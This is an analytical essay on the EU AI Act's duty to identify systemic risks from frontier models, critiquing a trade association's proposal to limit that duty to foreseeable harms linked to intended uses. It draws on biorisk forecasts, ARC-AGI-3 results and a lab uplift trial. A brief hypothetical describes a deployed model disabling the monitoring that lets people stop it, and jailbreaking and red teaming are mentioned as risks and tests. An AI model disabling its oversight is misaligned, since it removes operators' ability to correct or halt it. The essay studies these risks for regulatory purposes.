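# Limiting systemic-risk identification to foreseeable harms from an AI model's intended uses

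## The duty to identify systemic risks and the proposal to narrow it

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on AI, requires companies that develop the most capable AI models to identify, assess and reduce "systemic risks". A risk is systemic if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out how a company can show that it meets this obligation. In November 2024, while the Code was still a draft, a trade association called ACT | The App Association proposed that companies should have to identify only risks that are both foreseeable and reasonably related to a model's intended uses. The dispute over that proposal is about which dangers a company must look into before it releases a model.

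### Models and systems

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. The definition appears alongside the law's text in *Article 55*, part of an online edition of the Act maintained by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. The language models behind chatbots are a familiar example, since the same model may draft letters, write software and summarise medical papers. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic) and if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, typically takes about that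 much computation. The rule has exceptions, because a model may lack generality despite exceeding the threshold or be quite general despite falling below it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 97*, a passage from the Act's explanatory preamble, distinguishes models from AI systems because a model needs further components, such as a user interface, before it becomes a system. A provider (the company that develops a model or system and places it on the market under its own name) can supply a bare model through a programming interface, as a download or as a physical copy, and other firms then build systems on it. Under the European Commission's *Recital 100*, a system that can serve a variety of purposes because of the model inside it is a general-purpose AI system. Other systems do one job, such as sorting job applications. The maker of a single-purpose system can usually state its purpose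 in a sentence, but the provider of the underlying model can hardly do the same, because much of what the model ends up doing depends on firms and users the provider may never meet.

The rules on models continue to apply when a model is part of an AI system. If a company builds its own model into its chatbot and offers the chatbot to the public, the model also counts as being on the market under Recital 97, and the company must meet the duties for both models and systems.

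### Which models fall under the systemic-risk rules

Most general-purpose models do not count as posing systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model does if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act elsewhere explains as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission may also designate a model as equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Because capabilities are hard to measure in advance, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total, a hundred times the rule-of-thumb figure for general-purpose models. That threshold remained in force in the consolidated text of July 2026.

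A provider whose model crosses the threshold, or is going to, must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider can argue in the same notification that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The presumption stands until the Commission decides.

The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter wrote that they had assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro were leading models in mid-2025. They also warned that the computation threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, many well behind the frontier, and urged the Commission to update it. Their statement accompanies the chapter's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

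### What Article 55 requires

The European Commission's *Article 53* lists the basic duties of every provider of a general-purpose model: to keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds four more for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it fail or do harm. It must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. It must also protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack.

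Article 55's duty to assess covers risks that may stem from a model's development, its placing on the market, or its use. The article does not qualify the word "use", so the duty is not confined to the uses a provider intended.

Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the Code or by persuading the Commission that their own means are adequate. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

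### From identification to report

The Code explains how to assess a systemic risk, which Article 55 does not. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and the European Commission counted over 1,400 participants and more than 1,600 written submissions. A company that signs the Code (a signatory) commits to carrying out a full assessment at least before it places a model on the market, and to repeating it when circumstances change, such as when the model gains new capabilities or people begin to use it in a materially different way.

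The signatory starts by identifying systemic risks. It lists risks that could stem from the model, drawing on research, records of past incidents and what it knows of similar models. It examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic, then adds four risks that the Code specifies in advance. It also writes scenarios for every risk on the resulting list, describing how the harm might come about. For cyberattacks, one scenario might be that a criminal group uses the model to find and exploit flaws in hospital software.

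To analyse each listed risk, the signatory gathers background information, from literature reviews to expert interviews, and runs evaluations of the model. These may be question sets, simulated tasks or "human uplift studies", which measure how much better people perform a task with the model's help than without it. The signatory combines the results into an estimate of how likely and how severe the risk is, in words or numbers, and keeps collecting evidence after release.

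The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It will normally have defined risk tiers in terms of measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. It must leave a safety margin, because tests can miss some of a model's capabilities and users may find ways around its safeguards. It may proceed only if it finds both each identified risk and the overall risk acceptable.

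If a systemic risk is not acceptable, the company mitigates it. The company can withhold the model, restrict access to vetted users, filter dangerous material out of the training data, monitor the model's inputs and outputs, or train the model to refuse certain requests. It then repeats the process, starting with risk identification.

The company puts the results in a Model Report, which is normally due to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market. The company explains in the report why it considers the risks acceptable, how it identified and analysed them, and what its safeguards and their limits are. It also supplies at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can form its own impression.

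All of this work depends on the initial list of risks. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the procedure as a cycle that a provider repeats until the level of risk is acceptable "across all identified risks". If a company leaves a risk off the list, it writes no scenario, designs no test and sets no tier for that risk, builds no safeguard against it except by accident, and has nothing about it to put in the report. The safety margin doesn't help, because it only widens an estimate that somebody has already made. Mistakes made later in the process are easier to catch. An official who reads that a company considers a danger unlikely can ask for the evidence and dispute it, but has no figure to dispute if the report omits the danger.

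A risk left off the list can be added later. The Code requires evaluations to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and it requires signatories to take account of incidents and of information from the AI Office. But evaluators run those tests while studying a risk already on the list, and they will mostly find unexpected behaviour related to that risk. Incidents tend to come to light after the model is in use and some harm has occurred or nearly occurred.

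This is a reason for fixing some entries beforehand. The four risks that every signatory must assess, whatever else it finds, are these:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: a model could make attacks or accidents with such materials easier to bring about or more destructive, for instance by helping people who lack the expertise.
- Cyber offence: a model could enable sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
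- Harmful manipulation: a model could serve to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who take high-stakes decisions, through persuasion or deception.
- Loss of control: people could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model reliably.

### The App Association's proposal

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* contained a taxonomy of systemic risks and measures for assessing them. Its drafters asked for written comments by 28 November 2024, and ACT | The App Association (ACT) replied that day through the official survey form.

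The App Association's *About ACT* describes ACT as a global trade association for small and medium-sized technology companies that make mobile and web apps, manufacture connected devices and provide services to other businesses. Such firms are far more likely to build on somebody else's model than to train one at the frontier, so few, if any, would owe the duties in Article 55. According to The Star's *Apple flexes muscle as quiet power behind app developer group* (2022), ACT gets the vast majority of its funding from Apple, which is not a member, and four former employees said Apple had a dominant part in shaping its policy positions. That report is two years older than the survey response, so it cannot show who influenced the response, but it is a reason not to read the response simply as the view of small developers.

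In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), The App Association (ACT) repeatedly proposed that risks should count only if they are "foreseeable and reasonably related to the intended use cases of the relevant AI". ACT applied this test to the taxonomy as a whole, and separately to the types, nature and sources of systemic risk within it. It also applied the test to the risks that a provider identifies in its own model, the indicators the provider uses to measure them, and the provider's forecasts of future risks. ACT wrote that requiring the inclusion of "hypothetical or unlikely edge use cases" served no public interest. The proposal reflected a concern about the cost of compliance, above all for small companies.

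In other answers, ACT made the milder request that the intensity and frequency of assessment scale with the harms that are foreseeable and reasonably likely in intended uses. A provider could follow that principle and still list every serious danger, assessing the remote ones briefly and the pressing ones at length. The formula for identification, by contrast, takes the excluded risks off the list.

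The draft's measure on exploratory work called for open-ended red teaming by qualified third parties, including academics and representatives of civil society. Red teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and in open-ended red teaming, the testers have no fixed list of weaknesses to look for. ACT asked the drafters to delete this method because it thought the method unsuitable for some risk assessments. It did not object to other exploratory work, provided that the work depended on foreseeable and likely harms. ACT's reason is an argument for making open-ended red teaming optional, not for deleting it. Deletion would have removed from the measure the kind of testing best suited to finding a risk that the provider had not thought of.

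ACT supported testing for bias and safety problems. It expected the assessment measures to improve providers' safety work somewhat, but at a high cost.

The formula sets two conditions, and a risk must meet both. ACT's comment on the taxonomy is a little imprecise on this point, but its comment on identification is clear that the list should include "only those" risks that are foreseeable and reasonably related to intended uses. This would exclude a foreseeable risk that has no reasonable relation to the model's intended uses, as well as a risk that arises in ordinary use but that nobody could have foreseen. When the survey asked specifically about AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, ACT answered that the taxonomy should acknowledge such illegal conduct when the risk is foreseeable and reasonably related to the intended use cases, although few providers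 would ever describe producing this material as an intended use. The answers on these measures define neither "foreseeable" nor "reasonably related", and the reach of the proposal depends heavily on how one reads those terms.

The objection is that deliberate misuse, unplanned uses and loss of control can all fall outside a model's intended uses, even if a provider could easily anticipate them. Under the narrower scope, a provider could complete its list of systemic risks without examining any of the three.

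## Intended use, and what it means for a risk to be related to it

ACT wanted providers to identify only risks related to a model's "intended use cases", a phrase that the AI Act does not define. The nearest term in the Act is "intended purpose", which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as the use for which the provider intends an AI system, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider sets this purpose in its instructions for use, promotional and sales materials, statements, and technical documentation, regardless of how customers actually use the system.

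If the manual and sales brochure for software that ranks job applicants describe it as a tool for shortlisting candidates for office jobs, that is its intended purpose. An employer who uses it to decide whom to dismiss is using it outside that purpose. The provider might well have foreseen this, and the Act has a separate term for such cases, "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

The concept of "intended purpose" comes from EU product safety law, according to CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*. It suits a lift or a toy, because the manufacturer designs the product for one use and can describe that use in the manual. The AI Act uses the concept mainly to classify systems. A system is "high-risk", and must meet much stricter requirements, if the provider intends it for one of a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring,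 or as a safety component in certain regulated products. Other definitions in the Act also rely on the term, such as "performance", which means a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose.

The definition in Article 3(12) covers only systems. The Act's definitions of a general-purpose AI model and of systemic risk rest on capabilities and effects, and neither mentions a purpose. However, Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, examined the political deal that preceded the final law and found that it required providers to document a model's intended tasks, the types of system compatible with it, and the usage policies. An official could therefore consult this documentation to find the intended uses. But an entry such as "generating and analysing text" would cover almost anything, and the documentation duty is separate from the duty to assess systemic risks.

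Systems and models also differ in what happens when someone changes their purpose. If a firm turns a general-purpose system that is not high-risk into a tool for ranking applicants, the firm takes on the provider's duties for the new use. The law can rely on a system's intended purpose because someone becomes responsible when that purpose changes. This does not work when a criminal repurposes a language model for cyberattacks, because the criminal will not carry out a risk assessment.

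### Three meanings of intended use

For a general-purpose model, "intended use" could mean the uses the provider advertises, every use its acceptable use policy (its list of permitted and forbidden uses) permits, or every task the provider trained the model to do well. The choice of definition greatly affects what a provider must examine.

Suppose a company advertises its model for drafting business documents and answering customers' questions. Its usage policy forbids work on malware and weapons but does not mention medical advice or share trading. The company has also trained the model intensively on programming and chemistry problems, hoping to improve its general reasoning.

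If only advertised uses count, the company has to consider faulty contracts and invented answers to customers, including the chance that thousands of firms rely on the same mistake. It can ignore harm from medical advice, even if many people ask the model for it. Another company could advertise an identical model for different uses and have to consider different risks.

If intended use means every use the policy permits, it includes medical advice and share trading. The company would then have to consider, for example, whether many trading programs built on its model might all sell at the same moment. This definition would still leave out malware and weapons, because providers tend to forbid the uses they consider most dangerous.

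The trained tasks include programming and chemistry, although the company never advertised either. Whether a trained task includes a harmful use depends on how the task is described. "Writing software" includes writing malware, while "writing software for legitimate purposes" does not. The company has probably also trained the model to refuse requests for malware, and could argue that writing malware is the opposite of a trained task. Developers also do not train for every ability separately. Kutterer cited research indicating that models could gain capabilities unpredictably as developers scale them up, and it is hard to call an unexpected ability a task the developers trained for.

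Lawyers and officials have already argued about who decides an AI system's intended purpose. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm's commentary, sets out the view that users define it for tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, because they determine the specific use. That view is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to the provider's intention and materials.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the provider decides a system's intended purpose. But if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples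 or marketing promote them. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission published them in May 2026 as a draft for consultation. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a software vendor's guide, the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

The guidelines do not cover the identification of systemic risks. If the AI Office took the same approach to models, a provider that sold its model as suitable for everything could hardly claim a short list of intended uses. This would address providers that forbid a use in their terms but profit from it anyway. It would do little about biological weapons, because a provider can clearly exclude that use in all its materials and has no wish to promote it.

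### Strict and loose readings of "reasonably related"

People who agree on a model's intended uses could still disagree about which risks are "reasonably related" to them. On a strict reading, the harm must arise while somebody is using the model as intended. On a loose reading, the harm only has to involve an ability that the model needs for its intended use.

A company might offer researchers a biology assistant for designing medicines. On the strict reading, the company would examine whether the assistant might suggest a harmful drug or overlook a side effect. It would not examine whether someone could use the assistant to help design a toxin, because that is not an intended use. The loose reading includes that risk, because predicting how a molecule will act in the body is useful for designing both medicines and toxins.

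Even the strict reading covers some widespread harms from a coding assistant. If the assistant tends to write the same insecure code for everyone, ordinary use could spread one flaw through thousands of products. Only the loose reading also covers an attacker who has the assistant search a hospital's software for weaknesses, because an assistant that can find and repair flaws in its customers' code already has much of the ability that an attacker needs.

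Some people who use a general chatbot for emotional support may become dependent on it or take bad advice from it at a vulnerable moment. If the provider advertises the chatbot for office work and its policy doesn't mention emotional support, the strict reading puts these harms out of scope if intended uses are the advertised ones, and in scope if they are the permitted ones. On the loose reading this distinction hardly matters, because office work and emotional support both require holding a fluent and responsive conversation.

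The strict reading covers some loss-of-control risks but probably not others. If a company uses a model to run its servers, as the provider intended, and the model disables the monitoring that lets people stop it, even the strict reading covers that. It would probably not cover the same behavior on the provider's own computers during development, before the model had an intended use.

ACT did not say which reading it meant. Its suggestion that illegal sexual images could be related to intended uses makes more sense on the loose reading, because no respectable provider intends its model to make such images. Its objection to "edge use cases" seems closer to the strict reading.

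The loose reading avoids most of the gaps, but it does little to limit which risks a provider must identify. A general-purpose model has so many intended uses that nearly every ability serves at least one. A provider would therefore end up with almost the same list of risks as under capability-based identification, which starts from what a model can do and what could go wrong. The word "reasonably" might exclude a few harms in which the shared ability plays only a minor part, but ACT offered no test for deciding which. The formula saves providers substantial work only on something like the strict reading, which leaves out deliberate misuse.

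### How the lawmakers dealt with the problem

The EU institutions met the same difficulty while drafting the Act, and they changed their approach several times. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 classified stand-alone systems as high-risk based on their intended purpose. It required companies that supplied pre-trained models to do little more than cooperate with the makers of finished systems. Kutterer explains that the Commission was thinking mostly of narrow models trained for specific tasks, such as classifying images.

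In November 2021 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, considered a compromise text drafted by its Slovenian presidency. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), general-purpose AI systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". The Act's requirements depended on an intended purpose, so placing such a system on the market would not have triggered any of them.

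The French presidency reversed course in 2022 and added a title on general-purpose systems. BusinessEurope, a federation of employers' associations, objected that broad rules for such systems conflicted with the Act's risk-based approach and had not been in the Commission's draft. The Council still kept separate rules for general-purpose systems in its position of 6 December 2022, adopted days after the launch of ChatGPT. A general-purpose system that might be used as a high-risk system or as part of one would have to meet an adapted version of the high-risk requirements. Wherever those requirements referred to a system's intended purpose, the provider was to read this as its *possible* use in high-risk settings.

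The same text exempted a provider from the rules if it explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions or the accompanying information. Kutterer concluded that providers could avoid regulation through their use policies. But the provider had to make the exclusion in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. The provider of a popular chatbot would often have had such a reason. The Council's approach had another gap, because it covered only the listed high-risk uses, which did not include building weapons.

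The Parliament had been slower and could take ChatGPT into account. Its June 2023 position placed duties directly on providers of "foundation models", which it defined as models trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to many tasks. Their main duty, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2023) summarises it, was to demonstrate through design, testing and analysis that they had properly identified and mitigated reasonably foreseeable risks. The committee's May version, quoted in Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*, named risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, among others. This duty shared the foreseeability condition of the formula that ACT would later propose, but not its condition that risks be related to intended uses.

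Some companies found even that too broad. In September, Microsoft (2023) asked the negotiators to replace "reasonably foreseeable risks" with "identified risks". It argued that risks usually depend on context, and that many are foreseeable only to the firm deploying a model for a specific use. The argument has some force, but the proposed wording was circular. It would have required providers to identify only the risks they had already identified, which would have let each provider decide how far to look.

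The political agreement of 8 December 2023 introduced systemic risk as a new category and tied it to the most capable models. The final Act appeared in July 2024 with a separate chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service, describes the Act as taking two parallel approaches, regulating systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Intended purpose remained central to the rules on high-risk systems.

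ACT was therefore asking, in November 2024, for the Code to adopt a limit that the Act itself does not contain. Its other condition, foreseeability, had a better basis in the text, since the definition of systemic risk includes "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". The drafting history is not conclusive, because systemic risk entered the text only in the last round of negotiations and none of these drafts shows lawmakers considering and rejecting ACT's exact formula. But lawmakers had twice tried an approach to general-purpose AI based on purpose, once as a reason to have no rules and once with an exemption for excluded uses, before they based the rules on capabilities.

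### ESM3, a specialist model with dual-use abilities

Under the final Act, too, a model's capabilities alone do not determine whether the systemic-risk rules apply, because those rules cover only general-purpose models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of protein-design models that may fall outside the rules for this reason. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence of building blocks, its three-dimensional shape or its biological function, and the model fills in the rest. It is useful for developing vaccines and treatments. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download for academic research, while the developer, EvolutionaryScale, offers the two larger ones only through an online interface with safety filters.

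The danger comes from the same abilities. Qureshi and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation. These judgements were subjective, and the team based them on the model's documentation without testing them by experiment. They also acknowledged that an attacker would still need materials and a laboratory, and that other researchers think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

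Whether ESM3 is a general-purpose model depends on what "generality" means, because it performs many tasks but all of them concern proteins. The preamble to the Act suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general, which favours including ESM3. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models favour excluding it. Their criteria include the ability to generate language, and they give a model trained specifically for modelling weather or physical systems as an example of what is not covered. Qureshi and colleagues concluded that ESM3 does not appear to be meaningfully regulated by the Act.

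The paper also puts the smallest version's training at 1.07 × 10^24 operations, well above the Commission's rule-of-thumb threshold of 10^23. That figure is probably wrong. A standard estimate is six operations per parameter for each token, or unit of training data. With 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens that the paper reports, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^21. The higher figure fits the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, much better. If the lower estimate is right, the version that anyone can copy and run without filters meets neither the computation threshold nor the language criterion, and the case for treating it as general-purpose is weaker than the paper suggests.

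ESM3 is not a direct test of ACT's proposal, because it is excluded when officials classify the model, before its provider has to identify any systemic risks. The two cases are similar in that the model's specialist purpose matters in both. Even if such a model did fall under the rules, a provider that described it as a tool for medical research and read "reasonably related" strictly could leave weapons off its list of risks. A loose reading would require the provider to include them, because designing useful proteins takes much the same abilities as designing harmful ones.

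Qureshi and colleagues proposed four remedies. The Commission could read "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3 as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, or it could revise its guidelines so that a model counts as general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks within one field. Lawmakers could amend the Act to allow designation of dangerous models that are not general-purpose. The EU could also use other instruments, such as export controls on dual-use goods. The team preferred designation together with revised guidelines, because the Commission could do both without new legislation.

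## Foreseeability: what a provider can be expected to anticipate

ACT's formula also required a risk to be foreseeable. The AI Act includes a similar condition in its definition of systemic risk but does not explain what "reasonably foreseeable" means. A common-sense definition is that a harm is reasonably foreseeable if a competent provider, after proper inquiries, ought to anticipate it. This definition does not settle who has to anticipate the harm, when, in how much detail, or after how much inquiry. Depending on the answers, either nearly all or hardly any of the harms from a language model count as foreseeable.

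### Four questions about foreseeability

Suppose a criminal group uses a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and shuts down its intensive care unit. If the test is whether the provider foresaw the attack, a company without security specialists can truthfully say it didn't, which gives it a reason not to hire any. A standard based on what a competent expert would foresee removes that reason. However, an outside expert has usually not tried the model before its release, while the provider knows what it trained the model on and how the model performed in internal tests. The fairest standard is therefore what a competent expert with the provider's information would foresee.

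The answer may also change over time. At release the model might be too weak to carry out the attack, but a year later somebody might publish a tool that makes it strong enough. If the provider only has to consider what it could have foreseen at release, it never has to consider that attack. The App Association (ACT) complained that continuous identification of risks is expensive for small companies. It did not oppose assessments during training, deployment and afterwards, as long as they kept to foreseeable and reasonably likely harms. The release date matters most for a model that anyone can download, since the provider cannot recall the copies. ACT noted that open-source approaches may be less effective at preventing malfeasance.

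A provider can be expected to anticipate that criminals could use a model's programming skill to find flaws in hospital software and interrupt care. That description is specific enough to write a scenario and design a test. The provider cannot predict the particular hospital, flaw and date, and if foreseeability required that much detail, no deliberate attack would be foreseeable. "Someone may use the model to do harm" is too general, because it is true of every model and does not help the provider decide what to test.

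The provider could learn from an afternoon's reading that its model might be used to attack hospitals' computers, since criminals have attacked them for years. Finding out whether the model can carry out such an attack might take specialists weeks. Other risks might appear only in a long experiment with human subjects. A provider will have a short list if it has to anticipate only the risks that are obvious without testing, but it will never finish if it has to anticipate everything that any test could reveal.

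### Foreseeable and likely harms

A harm can be easy to foresee and still very unlikely. A dam's builders can foresee that an earthquake might break it, although most dams never go through a strong one.

In its survey response, ACT (The App Association) asked for "foreseeable" risks in the taxonomy and the provider's list of risks, but for severity tiers, evaluations, exploratory work and mitigation it wrote of "foreseeable and reasonably likely" risks or harms. This could be sensible if foreseeability decides which risks are listed and likelihood helps to decide how much effort each one gets. But ACT also wanted to keep "unlikely edge use cases" out of the taxonomy, which makes likelihood a condition for listing a risk. In its response to the Code's second draft, ACT again asked for the systemic-risk measures to focus on what is foreseeable.

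Suppose a provider is considering two risks. Each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that its model helps somebody cause an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. There is also a 1 in 2 chance each year that the model's wrong advice about medicine doses kills 10 people. The expected number of deaths, which is the average over many such years, is the probability multiplied by the number of deaths:

- Epidemic: 1/10,000 × 100,000 = 10 deaths a year
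- Wrong doses: 1/2 × 10 = 5 deaths a year

The provider can foresee both, so both stay on the list under a foreseeability test. A likelihood test would exclude the epidemic, even though it is twice as large by this measure. A provider that made this mistake would almost certainly seem to have been right, because the epidemic has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening over ten years.

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. ACT likewise said, when surveyed about terminology, that "severity" is widely understood as separate from "probability" but paired with it. Under the Act's definition, a low probability alone does not show that a risk is small.

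The calculation depends on a probability that nobody can measure precisely. If the chance of the epidemic were below 1 in 20,000, its expected toll would be lower than that of the wrong doses. Someone could also invent a catastrophe, give it a tiny probability and demand that the provider study it. Requiring foreseeability gives some protection against this, because there must be a plausible route from what the model can do to the harm. But a provider has to analyse the risk of an epidemic to estimate its probability, and under the Code's procedure it analyses the risks on its list.

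### Expert forecasts of biological risk

The effectiveness of a duty to anticipate harm depends on how well anyone can anticipate it. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies predictions, carried out what it called the largest study yet of expert views on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons. Its *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the results. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if language models reached various levels of ability.

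The median expert put the baseline risk of such an epidemic at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to solve problems in laboratory experiments. The generalists gave similar answers. Even if the epidemic killed only 100,000 people, the increase of 1.2 percentage points would mean 1,200 more expected deaths a year. But there would still be a 98.5% chance of no such epidemic in a given year, so a provider that listed only likely harms could leave it out.

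Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. Working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the Institute found that OpenAI's o3 could already do so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The experts understood why the ability would matter but were wrong by at least five years about when it would arrive. A provider relying on their opinion could have postponed addressing the risk until the end of the decade, though running the test on its own model would have revealed the ability straight away. The study is weaker evidence on whether experts would have thought of the danger unprompted, because the researchers described the scenarios to them.

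The experts put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. A provider controls only the protections on its own model, and it is unlikely to build them against a risk it has not listed.

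### Rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3

Informed opinion about AI can also go out of date within months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that tests how well a model copes with unfamiliar tasks. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, gets no instructions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. A score of 100% means completing every level in no more moves than a human baseline. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported that people could solve all the games and that the leading models scored below 1% as of March. It said that machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were "still well outside our reach".

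*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified scores on ARC-AGI-3 as 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2%, according to the technology news site The Decoder. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The games are harmless, and the Foundation did not predict when models would master them. They matter here because they require working out an unfamiliar environment without instructions, a skill that is useful for many tasks, including breaking into a computer network. The best score rose from under 1% to over 60% in about six months. The two scores come from different models, so they mainly show that a provider cannot assume its next model will be unable to do what its last one could not.

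Developers can prepare a model for a well-known test, and the ARC Prize Foundation believed this had happened, by accident or on purpose, with two earlier versions of ARC-AGI. The Decoder reported that the ARC Prize team attributed Opus 5's lead to better reasoning. Whether the improvement came from preparation or better reasoning, the developer was better placed than outsiders to foresee it.

The same model can also do far better with a different harness, the software that shows it each position, keeps its notes and carries out its moves. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. Zeng and colleagues raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing the model. Their harness had the model write each game's rules as a program, check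 the program against what happened, and use it to plan. They also gave the model a second attempt, with more computation, at any game on which it had scored under 80, and kept the better result, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempt.

Outsiders with access to a model can build harnesses like this and may find abilities the provider never saw, so it is risky to treat a model's poor test result as proof that a harm is unforeseeable. A provider would have to test with the best harness it can find and allow for better ones later.

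### A laboratory trial with novices

Experts have also overestimated what models could do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together represent the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 participants, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

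Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Models often gave the wrong genetic sequences and materials for one of the core tasks, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

This surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts that 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists made before the results came out. The median forecast was that 27% of participants would succeed with models and 12% without. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 40% and 30%, and the superforecasters were closest, with 16% and 8%. The groups were small, so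 the gaps between them may be due to chance. Still, it would be unwise to assume that virologists are the best judges of what an untrained person with a chatbot will manage, and a "competent expert" may need some skill in forecasting as well.

The models may still have helped participants. Because far fewer people succeeded than Hong and colleagues had expected, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. People with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and got further through nearly all the intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. They warned against using the result as a worst-case estimate, since newer models, better tools and more practised users could all change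 the outcome. The models they tested are now more than a year old.

Parry and colleagues surveyed the forecasters again three months later, and 65 of the 77 responded. After learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. It rose to 0.7% when the forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat with newer models, in which 25% of people with models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without.

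ACT could fairly cite this trial as a case where a much-discussed danger looked smaller once it was measured. The trial supports devoting fewer resources to a risk after examining it, but it is a poor reason to skip the examination, because the reassuring result came from a long and careful study of the kind of use that a narrow scope would tend to exclude.

### Testing as a source of foresight

In biology, then, experts were too slow to anticipate a capability and too ready to assume it would have practical effects. Testing corrected both errors. This is a problem for any rule that makes providers examine only foreseeable risks, because providers learn much of what they can foresee by examining risks.

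Suppose a provider tests its model only for drafting documents, answering customers and writing ordinary software, and so learns little about whether it can carry out cyberattacks. Without evidence that it can, the provider regards such attacks as hypothetical, leaves them off its list of risks and does not test for them. Each decision looks reasonable given the previous one, but the provider lacks evidence because of the tests it chose. A company that tested an identical model more widely would have to list more risks and do more work as a result.

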